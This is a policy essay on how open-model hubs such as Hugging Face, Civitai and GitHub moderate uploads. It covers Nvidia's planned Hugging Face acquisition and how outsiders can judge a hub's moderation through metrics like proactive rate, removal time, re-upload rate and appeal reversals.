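If most people get open models from one or two websites, whoever vets uploads there has a lot of influence over what the public can use. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face makes this a practical concern. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Reuters (cited in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models to the site, according to Huang, so its subsidiary would be vetting its competitors' uploads. Huang has promised that the site will stay open to models "from every model builder", but the announcement doesn't cover moderation disputes.

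Some defenders of open-source software go further and say that hubs shouldn't vet uploads at all. Stan summarises their case in an article on the AI Forensics report. They argue that a repository is not an undressing service, and that holding it responsible for what its users do would mean holding GitHub or any cloud provider responsible too. They think safeguards belong in the models and in the law.

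The best reply to concerns about giving hubs this power is that they already have it. Hugging Face can remove anything at its sole discretion, and it has done so without vetting most of what it hosts. Published rules, stated reasons and appeals would limit that discretion. GitHub isn't neutral either, since it bans tools made for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Even a hub that acts only on complaints exercises power when it decides what to remove.

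The reply is weaker on cost. If a law required every hub to run behavioural tests on every upload, Hugging Face could pay for it but a volunteer site probably couldn't, which would leave the largest hubs with even more of the market. It would be better to expect every hub to run the cheap checks, using shared tools and hash lists, and only hubs with the money and the traffic to run the expensive ones. To guard against an owner favouring its own models, a hub could publish how long it holds uploads from its parent company and from rivals.

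A hub's power also depends on how easily a rejected model can be uploaded elsewhere. After Civitai's bans, thousands of models reappeared on Hugging Face. Easier moves reduce the harm one hub's mistakes can do to uploaders, but they also make justified removals less effective. The claims that vetting is useless because models reappear and that it gives hubs decisive control can both be true only if they are about different models.

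### Judging a hub from outside

A hub could use a measure like Meta's proactive rate, the share of removals that it found before anyone reported them. But this share can rise even when moderation gets worse. Suppose a hub removes 100 models, 60 that it found and 40 that users reported, for a share of 60%. If it then hides its reporting form and reports fall to 10, the share rises to 60 ÷ 70, or 86%, although 30 more harmful models stay up. A large number of easy removals also distorts the share. If a scanner deletes 900 copies of one spam upload, the original 60% becomes 96% without any improvement in detecting deepfakes or malware. The share is useful only alongside the actual counts, broken down by type of violation.

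Hubs should measure time to removal from the upload, not from the first report. The number of downloads before removal is an even better measure. If a hub deletes most malware within an hour but leaves a few deepfake models up for five months, its median removal time can look excellent, so it should also report how long the slowest tenth of removals took.

The re-upload rate is the share of removed models that reappear within, say, 30 days. A hub that looks only for identical hashes misses altered copies, so its count will be too low. A low rate may therefore mean good blocking or poor detection, and an outsider needs to know how the hub searched to tell which.

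Reversals on appeal are easy to misread. If a hub removes 1,000 models, 50 uploaders appeal and 20 win, it has reversed 40% of appeals but only 2% of removals. The true error rate could be higher than 2%, because some uploaders with good cases never appeal. To estimate it, the hub could have a second reviewer check a random sample of removals.

GitHub appears to publish more moderation data than the specialised model hubs do. Its *Transparency Center* lists what automated scanning detected separately from what staff reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and it has a section on appeals and reinstatements. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, GitHub removed 47,228 projects on copyright grounds in 2025 and received 645 claims that a project bypassed copy protection. But GitHub mostly hosts ordinary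 software, so these figures don't show how well it handles AI models.

Civitai has released some counts through Thorn, including blocked uploads and monthly removals, but only for child safety. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have an equivalent of GitHub's page.

Outsiders can measure recall, the most informative figure, by uploading test files themselves, because they know which ones a hub ought to catch. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded six working attacks to Hugging Face with its permission, but six is too few for a precise estimate. If testers uploaded 50 files and the hub caught 40, its recall on such files would probably be between 67% and 89%. For deepfakes, testers could train adapters on images of volunteers and describe the adapters as an abuser would. They would need the hub's consent and a way to stop strangers from downloading the files, and they couldn't test for CSAM this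 way.

Audits of what is already on a site don't need the site's cooperation, and they can have consequences. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that, after the AI Forensics report, the European Commission said it was examining the findings. Readers still have to check what an audit measured. Stan wrote that Hugging Face enforces its policy on just 3% of the tools, but the 3% was the share of audited Spaces whose own code checked their outputs. It doesn't show how many Spaces Hugging Face's staff had reviewed or removed.
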